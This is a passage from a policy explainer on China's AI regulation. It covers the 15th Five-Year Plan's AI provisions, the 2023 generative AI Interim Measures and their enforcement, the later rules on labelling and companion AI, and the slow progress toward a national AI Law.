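At the same closing meeting, deputies passed the Law on National Development Plans by 2,753 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. China Daily (2026) reported that the bill had already gone through three readings in the NPC Standing Committee. The law took effect the day it passed, according to Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026).

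The law sets out the procedure that the 15th plan had just followed. The Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the NPC reviews and approves it, according to China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). CGTN reported that the draft law placed all planning work under the Party's leadership and required the State Council to base each plan on the Central Committee's "recommendations, decisions, and arrangements".

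This goes further than the Legislation Law, which has no step for Party approval, because the Party's step is now part of the legal procedure for national plans. A future State Council that drafted a plan without waiting for the Central Committee would presumably break a statute as well as defy the Party.

The law turned an old custom into a legal requirement. It came into force almost five months after the recommendations were issued, so it had no effect on how officials drafted the 15th plan, but it does matter for how they carry out the plan.

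### What the plan contains on AI

In a DigiChina forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 14th plan of 2021. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on AI safety in China, counts 30, perhaps because it counts passages rather than every use of the word. Most of the mentions concern building AI and getting people to use it. They cover chips, computing clusters, training data and uses from power grids to care for the elderly. The State Council took many of these sentences almost word for word from its own "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025.

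The main passage on regulation is one paragraph in chapter 14, and its verbs show how far along each task is. Officials are to "improve" security assessments, transparency rules and algorithm registration, under which companies file details of certain algorithms with the regulator. Registration and assessments already exist. Officials are to "promote the establishment" of risk management over the whole life of an AI system, which suggests that the drafters did not think China had this yet. They are only to "explore" rules on who owns what AI produces and on how developers, operators and users should share responsibility.

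The same paragraph includes a system for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. These three parts come from Xi's April 2025 study session speech, except that the plan changes his "technology monitoring" to *anquan* (safety or security) monitoring. The new wording makes it a little clearer what officials should look for, but not whether they should worry more about faulty models or hostile users. The only harms mentioned are data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information. The paragraph does not name an agency to run the system or set a deadline for completing it.

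The 14th plan mentioned AI safety once, in a call for "accelerating AI safety technology innovation", which was a task for researchers. The 15th plan keeps a research task of this kind, in a box on frontier science that includes explainable algorithms and AI security technology, but it also gives regulators work to do. The newsletter's heading, which describes AI safety as entering the five-year plan "for the first time", is too strong, as the newsletter acknowledges a few paragraphs later. Still, the change from one research task to a set of regulatory ones is substantial for a plan that also has to cover subjects such as agriculture and transport.

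Another item in Chapter 12 that could matter for safety is a system for evaluating what AI models can do. It comes at the end of a section on improving models, so the drafters probably wanted it for comparing products. Testers could also use it to look for dangerous abilities if they were asked to.

The plan's measures on employment are more practical than those on most of the other risks. The government promises a mechanism to survey how AI affects jobs and to respond, with support for keeping workers on, retraining them and helping them find new work. Officials are also to strengthen AI's "job-creation effects" and to put AI-driven machines into work that is dangerous or short of labour. The government had announced earlier in the year that it was preparing a separate policy document on AI and employment.

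### "Exploring pathways" to general AI

In chapter 12, the State Council's list of technologies to encourage included "exploring pathways" for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that attracted a lot of attention abroad. The term can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or simply general-purpose AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023.

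Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, took the phrase to mean AGI. Johanna Costigan preferred "general-purpose", meaning AI with many uses rather than AI that thinks like a person. The plan's next sentence gives her reading some support, because it uses the same adjective for "general-purpose large models", which companies already sell. She also noticed that the phrase is in the plan but not in Li's work report for 2026, and concluded that the government sees general AI as worth pursuing but not urgent.

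That conclusion seems right, but Costigan also thought the phrase was as close as the plan came to AGI, and she may have missed a line. A box on brain science calls for "building" brain-inspired general intelligence systems, and "build" is a firmer verb than "explore". The line comes last in a list that is mostly about brain disease and measuring neural activity, and it has no date or budget, so it is hardly evidence of a crash programme. But it shows that the drafters had in mind at least two routes to general intelligence, only one of which uses large models.

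The plan also doesn't settle when regulators should step in. Officials are to try "sandbox" and "trigger-based" regulation in emerging industries, which in the plan include robots and other "embodied" AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained the two terms in the DigiChina forum. In a sandbox, the state lets companies test something in a limited zone that existing law would otherwise block. Under trigger-based regulation, companies go ahead and the state intervenes once a concrete risk appears. Zhang thinks this permissiveness helped China's internet economy grow, but warns that sudden changes of direction can frighten investors.

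Trigger-based regulation does not fit easily with risk management over a system's whole life, which should start before anything goes wrong. The Five-Year Plan puts the two ideas in different chapters and does not reconcile them, so the ministries will probably choose between them product by product.

### The premier's report and the planning commission's

Li's work report covers a single year and gives more immediate instructions. According to the newsletter, it is the first government work report to call for "improving AI governance". Earlier reports covered "AI Plus" and particular products, but not the rules for them. The 2026 report is also the first to call for new forms of "smart economy", according to Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026). Li wanted faster use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and he promised support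 for open-source AI communities.

The line on governance is very short, and according to the newsletter it is only a possible sign of more regulation during 2026. The Cyberspace Administration's draft on digital virtual humans came out less than a month later, but the agency had almost certainly been working on it before Li spoke.

The planning commission (NDRC) was more specific in its own report, calling for progress on AI legislation and for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A year earlier, it had asked only for safety and ethics to be part of AI research and use. In its report, the NPC Standing Committee was more cautious about legislation and promised research.

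Ministers added figures at press conferences. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with over 6,200 companies. The State Council's 2017 plan had set a target of 1 trillion yuan for 2030. If the two figures cover the same kinds of company, China passed that target five years early. Li Lecheng also said that AI should remain under human control.

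### What changed during the session

The text that deputies adopted differs in more than two dozen places from the draft they received. Few of the changes concern AI or related subjects.

| Subject | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied AI | Training, models and key components for robots | Adds in-depth research on "physical AI" |
| Legislation for emerging industries | Biomedicine and smart driving | Adds the low-altitude economy, such as drones |
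| Rules for trading data | "Improve" them | "Speed up" improving them |
| International digital cooperation | Mobile payments | Digital payments |
| Algorithm registration, security assessment, lifecycle risk and emergency response | Included | Same wording |
| "Exploring pathways" to general AI | Included | Same wording |
| Survey of AI's effect on jobs | Included | Same wording |

Strictly speaking, only the first row is a change to the wording on AI. "Physical AI" usually means AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through machines. The draft already had a good deal on robots, so the addition extends an existing theme. The two texts do not show who asked for it. It could have been a deputy, a CPPCC member, the NPC's finance committee or a ministry that changed its mind.

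The session changed the plan more clearly on other subjects. The adopted text has new promises to speed up legislation on childcare, introduce smaller school classes and tolerate failure in basic research. So the text was still open to additions in March, including some that would cost money. But the session added no named risk or responsible agency to the paragraph on AI regulation, either because no one tried to add one or because the attempt failed.

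The comparison suggests that the government had settled its position on AI regulation before the session opened. CPPCC members and deputies said a lot about AI in March, including warnings about autonomous hacking tools, but the regulatory wording did not change. This does not mean that everyone agreed about AI, because ministries usually argue about wording out of public view before a draft reaches the deputies.

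### Why officials follow a plan that has no penalties

A company that ignores the Five-Year Plan commits no offence. According to its preamble, the plan is meant to explain the state's strategic intentions, set the government's priorities and guide what everyone else does. Of its 20 main indicators, eight are "binding", meaning that the government has committed itself to meeting them, and the other 12 are "expected". The binding indicators cover schooling, carbon emissions, non-fossil energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production, and none is about AI. The closest to AI is an expected indicator, the share of the digital economy's core industries in GDP, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent.

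Most of the pressure on officials comes from their superiors and their budgets. Under the plan, the government is to tie its annual plans more closely to the five-year goals, coordinate fiscal and monetary policy with them, and improve how it assesses officials' overall performance. A local leader who wants money for a computing centre therefore has good reason to describe it in the plan's terms, though one who wants to build too many may have a harder time. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the DigiChina forum, read the phrase about "orderly" construction of computing facilities as the central government's attempt to stop local governments from wasting money on unneeded data centres.

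China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) argues that the new planning law also takes away much of the freedom that ministries and local governments had to adjust plans. The law's targets include plans that change whenever the staff do and vanity projects driven by a single powerful official. Tong Weidong of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission described the law more positively to CGTN, as a guarantee of continuity that would give investors stable expectations.

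Companies respond to money more than to the plan's text. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management gave several examples in the DigiChina forum. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese AI processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public-sector customers in effect required it. Sun argues that the state rarely needs to give orders because it makes following its priorities the cheapest choice.

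This works much better for adoption than for safety. A city can count AI projects and a bank can count loans, but managing risk over a system's life has no indicator and brings no obvious subsidy. Ben Murphy of CSET found the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics" even on innovation, which gets the funding.

Events can also make a plan outdated. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University pointed to solar power, where China added about 950 gigawatts in five years, far more than the 14th plan had led anyone to expect. AI is changing at least as fast as solar did, so the 2026 plan may be a poor guide to what Chinese companies are building by 2030.

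The safety tasks depend heavily on the regulators. The plan shows them that the leadership supports algorithm registration and security assessments, which should help them in arguments with other ministries. But it does not give them the legal grounds they need to add to a company's duties.

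## The generative AI measures of 2023, made by ministries without a vote

On 11 April 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The final version, called the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August, much sooner than a law normally would have. The legislature did not vote on the measures and the premier did not sign them, but they are still the main rule for chatbots and image generators in China.

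### The two rules that came first

The Cyberspace Administration could work quickly because it had already made two rules of the same type. The first, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which decide what an app shows its users and in what order. The second, in force since January 2023, covers deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media).

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) found that both sets of rules began with official worries about online content. The news app Toutiao was choosing stories by algorithm, which weakened the Party's control over what people read, and face-swap videos had become popular. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps endangered riders through the routes and deadlines they set, and the public outcry led regulators to add provisions on pay and rest for workers scheduled by algorithms. Technology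 companies persuaded regulators to replace "deepfake" with the milder term "deep synthesis". Sheehan concludes that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did more to shape the rules than Xi Jinping and other top leaders, who gave only general guidance.

The algorithm rules let users switch off recommendations and bar companies from using personal data to charge some customers unreasonably more than others. The deep synthesis rules introduced watermarks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), some of the other duties, such as one to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The most lasting product was the algorithm registry, which gave officials a tool they could reuse for generative AI and some experience in dealing with the companies.

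### Seven signatures

The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the April 2023 draft alone and took comments until 10 May. It adopted the measures at an office meeting on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, and published them on 13 July. The order at the front of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists the heads of seven bodies: the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission (NDRC), four ministries (education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security) and the broadcasting regulator.

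The measures get the legal grounds that a departmental rule needs from four statutes. The draft had already named three of them, the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final text added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* interpreted the added statute and the larger group of ministries as a sign that the government wanted to give companies more freedom.

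The NDRC, whose main concern is economic growth, signed the 2023 measures, though it had not signed the algorithm or deep synthesis rules. The Carnegie Endowment also attaches weight to its place as second signatory, because Chinese officials partly measure a ministry's influence by the order of signatures. That order may be less significant here, since the five ministries and commissions on the list appear in the State Council's usual order.

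### What changed between April and July

The law firm Zhong Lun compared the two Chinese texts article by article. Most of the changes eased the rules for companies.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public; research and in-house use expressly exempt |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
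| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Real names required | Requirement dropped |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases | None |

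The words "to the public", which limit the scope of the measures, were already in the draft, although The China Project treats them as new. A widely used English translation made the draft sound as if it also covered all research and development. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, thought that translation misleading, but they still found the draft unclear about, for example, a model that one company licenses for internal use. The final text mostly settles this. A bank is exempt when it gives its staff a chatbot, but not when it offers the same chatbot to its customers.

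The change on training data matters more. Developers collect much of their data from the open internet, and no one can guarantee that all of it is true. Language models also make things up, even when their data is good. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng's comparison of the two versions, describes the change as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. A false answer therefore no longer puts a company in breach by itself. The regulator has to look at what the company did to prevent it.

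Leaving fines out of the measures was a smaller concession than it seems. Regulators must first apply the penalties in the four statutes and other laws, some of which include fines. The measures' own penalties apply only where those laws set none. A fine of 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 dollars) would also have had little effect on a company the size of Baidu.

A few changes made the final text stricter than the draft. Companies must give inspectors technical and data support, where the draft had asked mainly for descriptions. The drafters also added an article that lets the Cyberspace Administration have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules.

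### Who asked for a softer text

Sun and Zeng used public statements by companies and lawyers to infer what commenters probably wanted. The closest match with the final text is on security assessments, which seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The final text includes that limit. Sun and Zeng also name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies as likely influences, along with research institutes under government bodies such as the industry ministry.

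The Carnegie Endowment similarly reports that scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly. The economy probably helped their case, as youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023 and the government was worried about falling behind the United States. Jia and Wang (2023) pointed out in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that the final text appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang had publicly encouraged the big technology companies.

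It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most, because they all pushed in the same direction. The seven scholars have the strongest case for having influenced a specific change, though the companies wanted it too.

### From filing to launch

The measures apply to a company's chatbot in China if the public can use it, even if only through an app that another company has built on top of it. The next question is whether the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures do not define this phrase, but it would be hard to argue that a chatbot that discusses news with millions of people falls outside it.

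A company whose service meets the test must submit an algorithm filing through the Cyberspace Administration's website. Han Kun (2023) explains that the deep synthesis rules require filings from both the company that runs the service and the company that supplies its technology. An app maker that uses another company's model therefore can't leave the filing to the model's developer. The law firm Haldanes describes a second filing, for the generative model itself.

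The company must also carry out a security assessment. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, testers ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model has to answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly", and the training data gets a similar screening. On this description, the assessment mainly covers what a model writes, so a model could pass it and still be very good at finding ways to break into computers.

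Details such as the 90 percent threshold come from technical standards rather than the measures themselves. The most important of these is the "basic security requirements" drawn up by TC260, a standards committee associated with the Cyberspace Administration. Companies influence these standards too. According to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an early version of the standard required a blacklist of data sources, which later drafts dropped. The standard lets companies train on users' conversations by default, as long as users can turn this off in four clicks or fewer.

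In practice, the filing requirement is close to a licensing requirement. Sheehan reports that some companies waited months for regulators to let them launch, and that others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had completed their filings and reportedly "received approval".

After launch, the company must label generated images and video, handle complaints, and take steps to keep children from becoming dependent on the service. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

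If a company breaks the measures and no statute sets a penalty, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Police and prosecutors can act only if the conduct also breaks public security or criminal law.

### The Shanghai penalties of June 2025

The first publicly disclosed penalties for domestic AI companies under the measures and the deep synthesis rules came in Shanghai in June 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). The city's branch of the Cyberspace Administration was running a campaign called "Bright Sword Huangpu" with the market regulator and others.

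Inspectors found generative AI websites that had skipped the security assessment and lacked adequate safeguards against prohibited content or misuse. They ordered the companies to take the services offline until they complied. Three companies put their services back online without approval or proper safeguards. Officials then summoned these companies for formal talks, ordered them to fix all the problems and opened investigations. Under the measures, a company that refuses a correction order risks suspension, so the three had made their position much worse.

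In one violation, a website cloned a user's voice without consent, which fell under the Personal Information Protection Law and the deep synthesis rules. Another website made fake pictures of public figures, and a third would write a guide to exposing someone's private information. Some produced pornographic or violent images, which regulators treated as a breach of the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures. Geopolitechs' account mentions no fine, and no compensation for the person whose voice was cloned.

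These penalties came 22 months after the measures took effect. Regulators had probably needed few public penalties because they did most of their work before launch, when they could withhold approval. But they could only withhold it from companies that applied. The Shanghai websites had skipped the assessment, so inspectors had to find them.

### Labels, companions and agents

The Cyberspace Administration has since used the same approach for narrower subjects. The content-labelling rules, in force since September 2025, build on a duty already in the deep synthesis rules. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* explains that the measures and a mandatory national standard together require both a visible label and a hidden one that software can read, on everything from text to virtual scenes. The rules have already led to penalties, if an April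 2026 TechNode report listed in Agentic Phenomenology's news digest *China AI* (2026) is right.

The rules on human-like companion services followed the 2023 pattern even more closely. The Cyberspace Administration again published the draft alone, on 27 December 2025, and took comments for about a month. Latham & Watkins (2026) reported that the agency issued the final measures on 10 April 2026 with the NDRC, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

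Companies had expected to fight over the draft, which would have required providers to get users' separate consent before training on their conversations, instead of offering an opt-out setting four clicks away. Chen He, a data compliance manager whose commentary ChinAI translated, predicted that AI companies would jointly object and that the final version would change significantly.

The scope narrowed in at least one way. The draft, which Huanqiu published in full, covered AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The final text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, covers only "continuous" emotional interaction. This includes an app that plays the same girlfriend every evening, but probably not an ordinary chatbot that sympathises with someone about a bad day.

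The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the final measures for loose definitions and for not making clear which companies they cover. They want regulators to consider a user's mental state when deciding who needs special protection, and to require a risk assessment before launch.

Guidance on AI agents is the newest of these documents. By 13 May 2026, techieray's newsletter was discussing China's "agentic AI implementation guidelines". Guidelines normally do not bind companies, but an agent that writes text for the Chinese public is also a generative AI service, so its provider has the same duties under the 2023 measures as a chatbot company.

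### Whether ministries should be making these rules

Chinese officials describe their approach as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". Sheehan makes the best-known case for it. Regulators write each rule for one problem, reuse tools from earlier rules, and leave the details to technical standards. They had a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022. They learned a lot from years of reviewing tests, and Sheehan thinks this has made enforcement more reasonable.

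He also notes that China largely caught up with the United States in AI during the same four years. He does not credit the regulations for this, and gives more weight to talent, capital and computing power. China's progress shows that heavy duties need not stop an industry from advancing, but not whether Chinese companies would have advanced faster without them.

Flexibility is also a risk for companies, because ministries can tighten a rule as quickly as they can loosen it. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and reassert it when they feel strong. If that is right, the concessions of July 2023 could be reversed once leaders feel more confident.

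In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2023) argued that the government was using the measures to support the industry rather than hold it back. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) added that the measures offer the Chinese public little protection. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, makes a related criticism, describing information control as a core design requirement of China's AI governance.

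The changes to the 2023 draft support Zhang on this point. The draft banned companies from building profiles of users from what they typed, and the final text does not. The drafters also removed a specific duty to stop generating content once a company learned that it violated someone's privacy or reputation, leaving only the general duty to act on illegal content. But the final text gives people a somewhat fuller right to see, correct and delete their personal data. They can complain to the company or a regulator, but the measures give them no right to compensation, so they have to claim it under another law.

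Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks some questions are too fundamental for ministry measures like these. In a newspaper commentary translated by Geopolitechs, she says a single national law is needed for issues including the legal status of AI and who is liable for harm. Quan Heng, an NPC deputy from Shanghai, has also called for such a law, partly because each of the existing data laws deals with only one element of AI.

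## The AI Law that has been planned since 2023

The State Council put a draft AI Law on its list of future bills in June 2023 and again in May 2024. In 2025 it dropped the title and promised only to "advance" AI legislation. In May 2026 it called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation. The government has not published a draft or named a drafter, and the NPC Standing Committee has not set a date for a first reading.

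### Four years of changing wording

The AI Law's first listing committed the government to very little. The State Council (2023) released that year's legislative plan on 6 June. Its annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), begins with 17 bills and names the bodies drafting each one. It then lists, without drafters or dates, 34 more bills that the State Council was preparing to submit. The AI Law is the 25th of these.

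The next plan came out on 9 May 2024 (State Council, *China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024). It again listed the draft AI Law as a preparatory item (Geopolitechs, 2024). The law firm Akin Gump told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the State Council "will submit" the draft that year, which overstates what a preparatory listing means.

The State Council dropped the AI Law from its legislative plan in 2025. Its *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) lists 16 bills with drafters and 25 preparatory ones, and none is about AI. The plan has only a general phrase on the subject. The Party's Central Committee had approved the plan, according to a summary of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), so the leadership at least accepted the change.

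| State Council plan | Where AI legislation appears | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Preparatory bills | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" |
| May 2024 | Preparatory bills | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" |
| May 2025 | Text of the plan, not the lists of bills | "Advance" legislation for AI's healthy development |
| May 2026 | Text of the plan, not the lists of bills | "Speed up" comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development |

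The 2025 phrase could have meant only a few amendments to other laws. The word "comprehensive" suggests that in 2026 the State Council wants a general law again, though it still does not use the title "AI Law". The State Council also promised better legislation on what AI systems depend on, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on the most important uses of AI.

The NPC Standing Committee did not change its wording to match. In 2025 it told the "relevant" bodies to promptly research and draft legislation on the healthy development of AI, with deliberation to follow as appropriate, and its 2026 plan repeats the instruction. The 2026 plan lists some preparatory laws by title, including a telecommunications law and a pharmacists law. AI comes after them as one of four broad topics, alongside taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. The committee has therefore not committed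 itself to a single AI statute.

Its annual reports are just as cautious. In March 2025 the committee promised to intensify research on legislation in fields such as AI and big data, according to *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025). A year later, Zhao Leji's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026) named more than two dozen laws that the committee would make or revise during the year, but for AI it again promised research.

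The two plans are compatible, because the committee cannot schedule a bill that no one has submitted. The committee could also take up an AI bill that is not listed in its 2026 plan, because the plan allows for bills that promote "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology.

Many of the other bills on the 2023 preparatory list have moved faster. At least eight of the 34 had passed by the end of the March 2026 session, including the National Parks Law and a revision of the Fisheries Law. Ten more are on the NPC Standing Committee's list for deliberation in 2026. Others have hardly moved, such as the telecommunications law, which is still a preparatory item. A preparatory listing is therefore a reasonable sign that a law will eventually come, but gives little indication of when.

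### What officials said in 2026

On 12 March, just after the NPC's annual session closed, Justice Minister He Rong said China would speed up research on laws for AI and the low-altitude economy, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). In the same remarks, she promised regulations on airspace management within the year but gave no such date for an AI law.

In April, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported on an article by Wang Hongyu of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. Wang published the article in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*, building on a speech he gave in 2024. MLex, a news service on regulation, found some new priorities in the article but much continuity with the speech. It describes Wang as a division chief in the commission's research office, while Geopolitechs calls him the office's director.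 Wang has explained the legislature's thinking on the AI Law in more detail than any other official there.

Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng repeated the new word "comprehensive" at a press conference on 27 May. But Huanqiu reported that she promised to speed up "research on and advancement of" the legislation. The State Council's plan had left out "research". Huang Wei, a deputy head of the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the legislature's plans at the same event, according to *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026) by the news service gmt8press.

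The planning commission (NDRC) has sounded more impatient. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The technology site IT之家 (2026) put a promise to speed up the "AI Law" in its headline, but the remarks it quotes are about monitoring risks and dealing with AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said China would review its experience of governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He called this legislation the main framework of a larger body of AI law. Separate legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and safety standards and ethical rules would cover the whole life of an AI system.

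"Foundational" goes a little further than the State Council's wording in May. It suggests a law that sets out principles and responsibilities for other rules to build on. The two justice officials talked about research and the NDRC official did not, perhaps because their jobs differ. The Ministry of Justice has to turn a policy into a text that fits with other laws, while the NDRC mostly has to get the policy carried out.

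None of these officials said when a bill would reach the legislature. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2027 could be the next sign. The Council of Chairpersons usually approves each year's plan in principle the previous December and revises it in April. It did so for 2023, according to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023), and for each year since. The public normally sees the plan only after the April revision, so the Council may decide on an AI bill months before companies hear about it.

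An AI bill would need a first reading by about May 2027 for the current legislature to pass it. The legislature's term ends in March 2028, and bills that go through three readings take about ten months on average. A later bill would probably fall to the next NPC, whose leaders will write their own five-year plan.

### No public drafter

The government has not said which body is drafting the law. The State Council assigns drafters to the numbered bills in its annual plans, but the AI Law has never been one of those bills. The NPC Standing Committee's phrase, "relevant" bodies, is too broad to identify the drafter.

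The Ministry of Justice is a strong candidate to draft the law. According to Xinhua, its duties include drafting laws or organising others to draft them, and its minister and vice-minister both spoke about AI legislation in 2026. The NDRC is also a candidate, since it coordinates the "AI Plus" policy and has made the most definite promises. The Cyberspace Administration has the most experience of writing AI rules. In 2024, however, Geopolitechs described the legislature as the body responsible for drafting the law.

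Other cross-ministry projects in the State Council's 2026 plan suggest how drafting of the AI Law might be divided. The Ministry of Justice and the NDRC are jointly drafting regulations on a unified national market, according to the translation by China IP Law Update. The Cyberspace Administration is working with the industry and public security ministries on the revised Measures on internet information services. An AI Law mainly about development would fit the first arrangement better, while one mainly about content and risk would fit the second.

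The content of the law would depend partly on who drafts it. An economic planning ministry is likely to start with investment, data and computing power, while an internet regulator is likely to start with filings and security assessments. Companies can't lobby effectively until they know who is drafting the law, although the larger ones may well know already.

### What the scholars propose

Chinese law professors have published their own full drafts, which are easy to mistake for official ones. CSET's translation of a March 2024 text introduces it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" and gives its subtitle as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". The Chinese subtitle means that scholars are making the proposal, but the English sounds as if the government had asked them for comments.

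The earliest of these drafts was a "model law" from a research project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research institute. The project published it in August 2023, two months after the AI Law first appeared in the State Council's plan. DigiChina's English version is *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A group of 20 scholars and experts released version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 as part of the same government-funded work, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* (2024).

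Version 2.0 uses a "negative list" of AI activities. A company would need a licence for anything on the list and would only have to register anything else. According to Akin Gump, this is meant to spare most of the industry heavy compliance costs. If the government left chatbots off the list, the rules for them could be looser than the present filing system.

The March 2024 draft came from seven law schools, according to Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024). Zhang Linghan helped write it, as did Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The draft treats some systems more strictly than others, gives special attention to "critical AI", and sets penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

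The model law and the March 2024 draft both put their heaviest requirements on a limited group of systems or activities. The model law requires permission before such an activity begins, while the March 2024 draft requires closer supervision of systems it classes as "critical AI." In 2025, NPC deputies proposed four categories, from prohibited to low-risk, much like those in the European Union's AI Act.

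Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* sets out situations in which a developer, provider or user would be liable for misuse. If a company adapted someone else's model for a medical app and a patient was harmed, a court would have to decide how much responsibility lay with the model's developer, the app company and the doctor who relied on the app. The 2023 measures on generative AI leave that question to other laws.

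Zhang and Yang's draft would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases and protect content that people make with AI's help. These provisions would probably please AI companies more than publishers. Wang Hongyu suggested in 2024 that courts and lawmakers could deal with training data sooner by interpreting existing law. That would leave one less dispute for the AI Law to settle.

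Deciding who should regulate AI is harder, because any answer would take power from someone. The first version of the model law proposed a national AI office. Several bodies now share responsibility for AI, and seven signed the 2023 measures. A single office could give companies one regulator to deal with, but the Cyberspace Administration would have to give up some of its authority or take over the new office itself.

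Zhejiang University added another proposal, covered by Caixin, in October 2026, more than three years after the law was first listed. The European Chinese Law Research Hub says expert drafts are a typical first step towards legislation, but that lawmakers have relied on them to varying degrees.

Scholars also disagree about what the law should do. *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was part of a journal symposium on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. In their introduction, the editors described faster legislation as the mainstream view among academics, but said that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in serious dispute. The government could cite those disputes as a reason to wait, though it has passed laws on other contested subjects.

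### Cities and provinces go first

Local congresses have moved ahead of the national one. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local regulations on promoting the AI industry in 2022. A much larger group followed in 2026, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the state-run news weekly 瞭望. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun first readings by October. Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading, while Hangzhou and Guangdong province had asked for public comments.

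These regulations still have "promotion" in their titles, and much of their content covers money, data, computing power and finding uses for AI. But local drafters have included more rules on risk than Shenzhen and Shanghai did in 2022, before chatbots became widely used.

| Subject | Where | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
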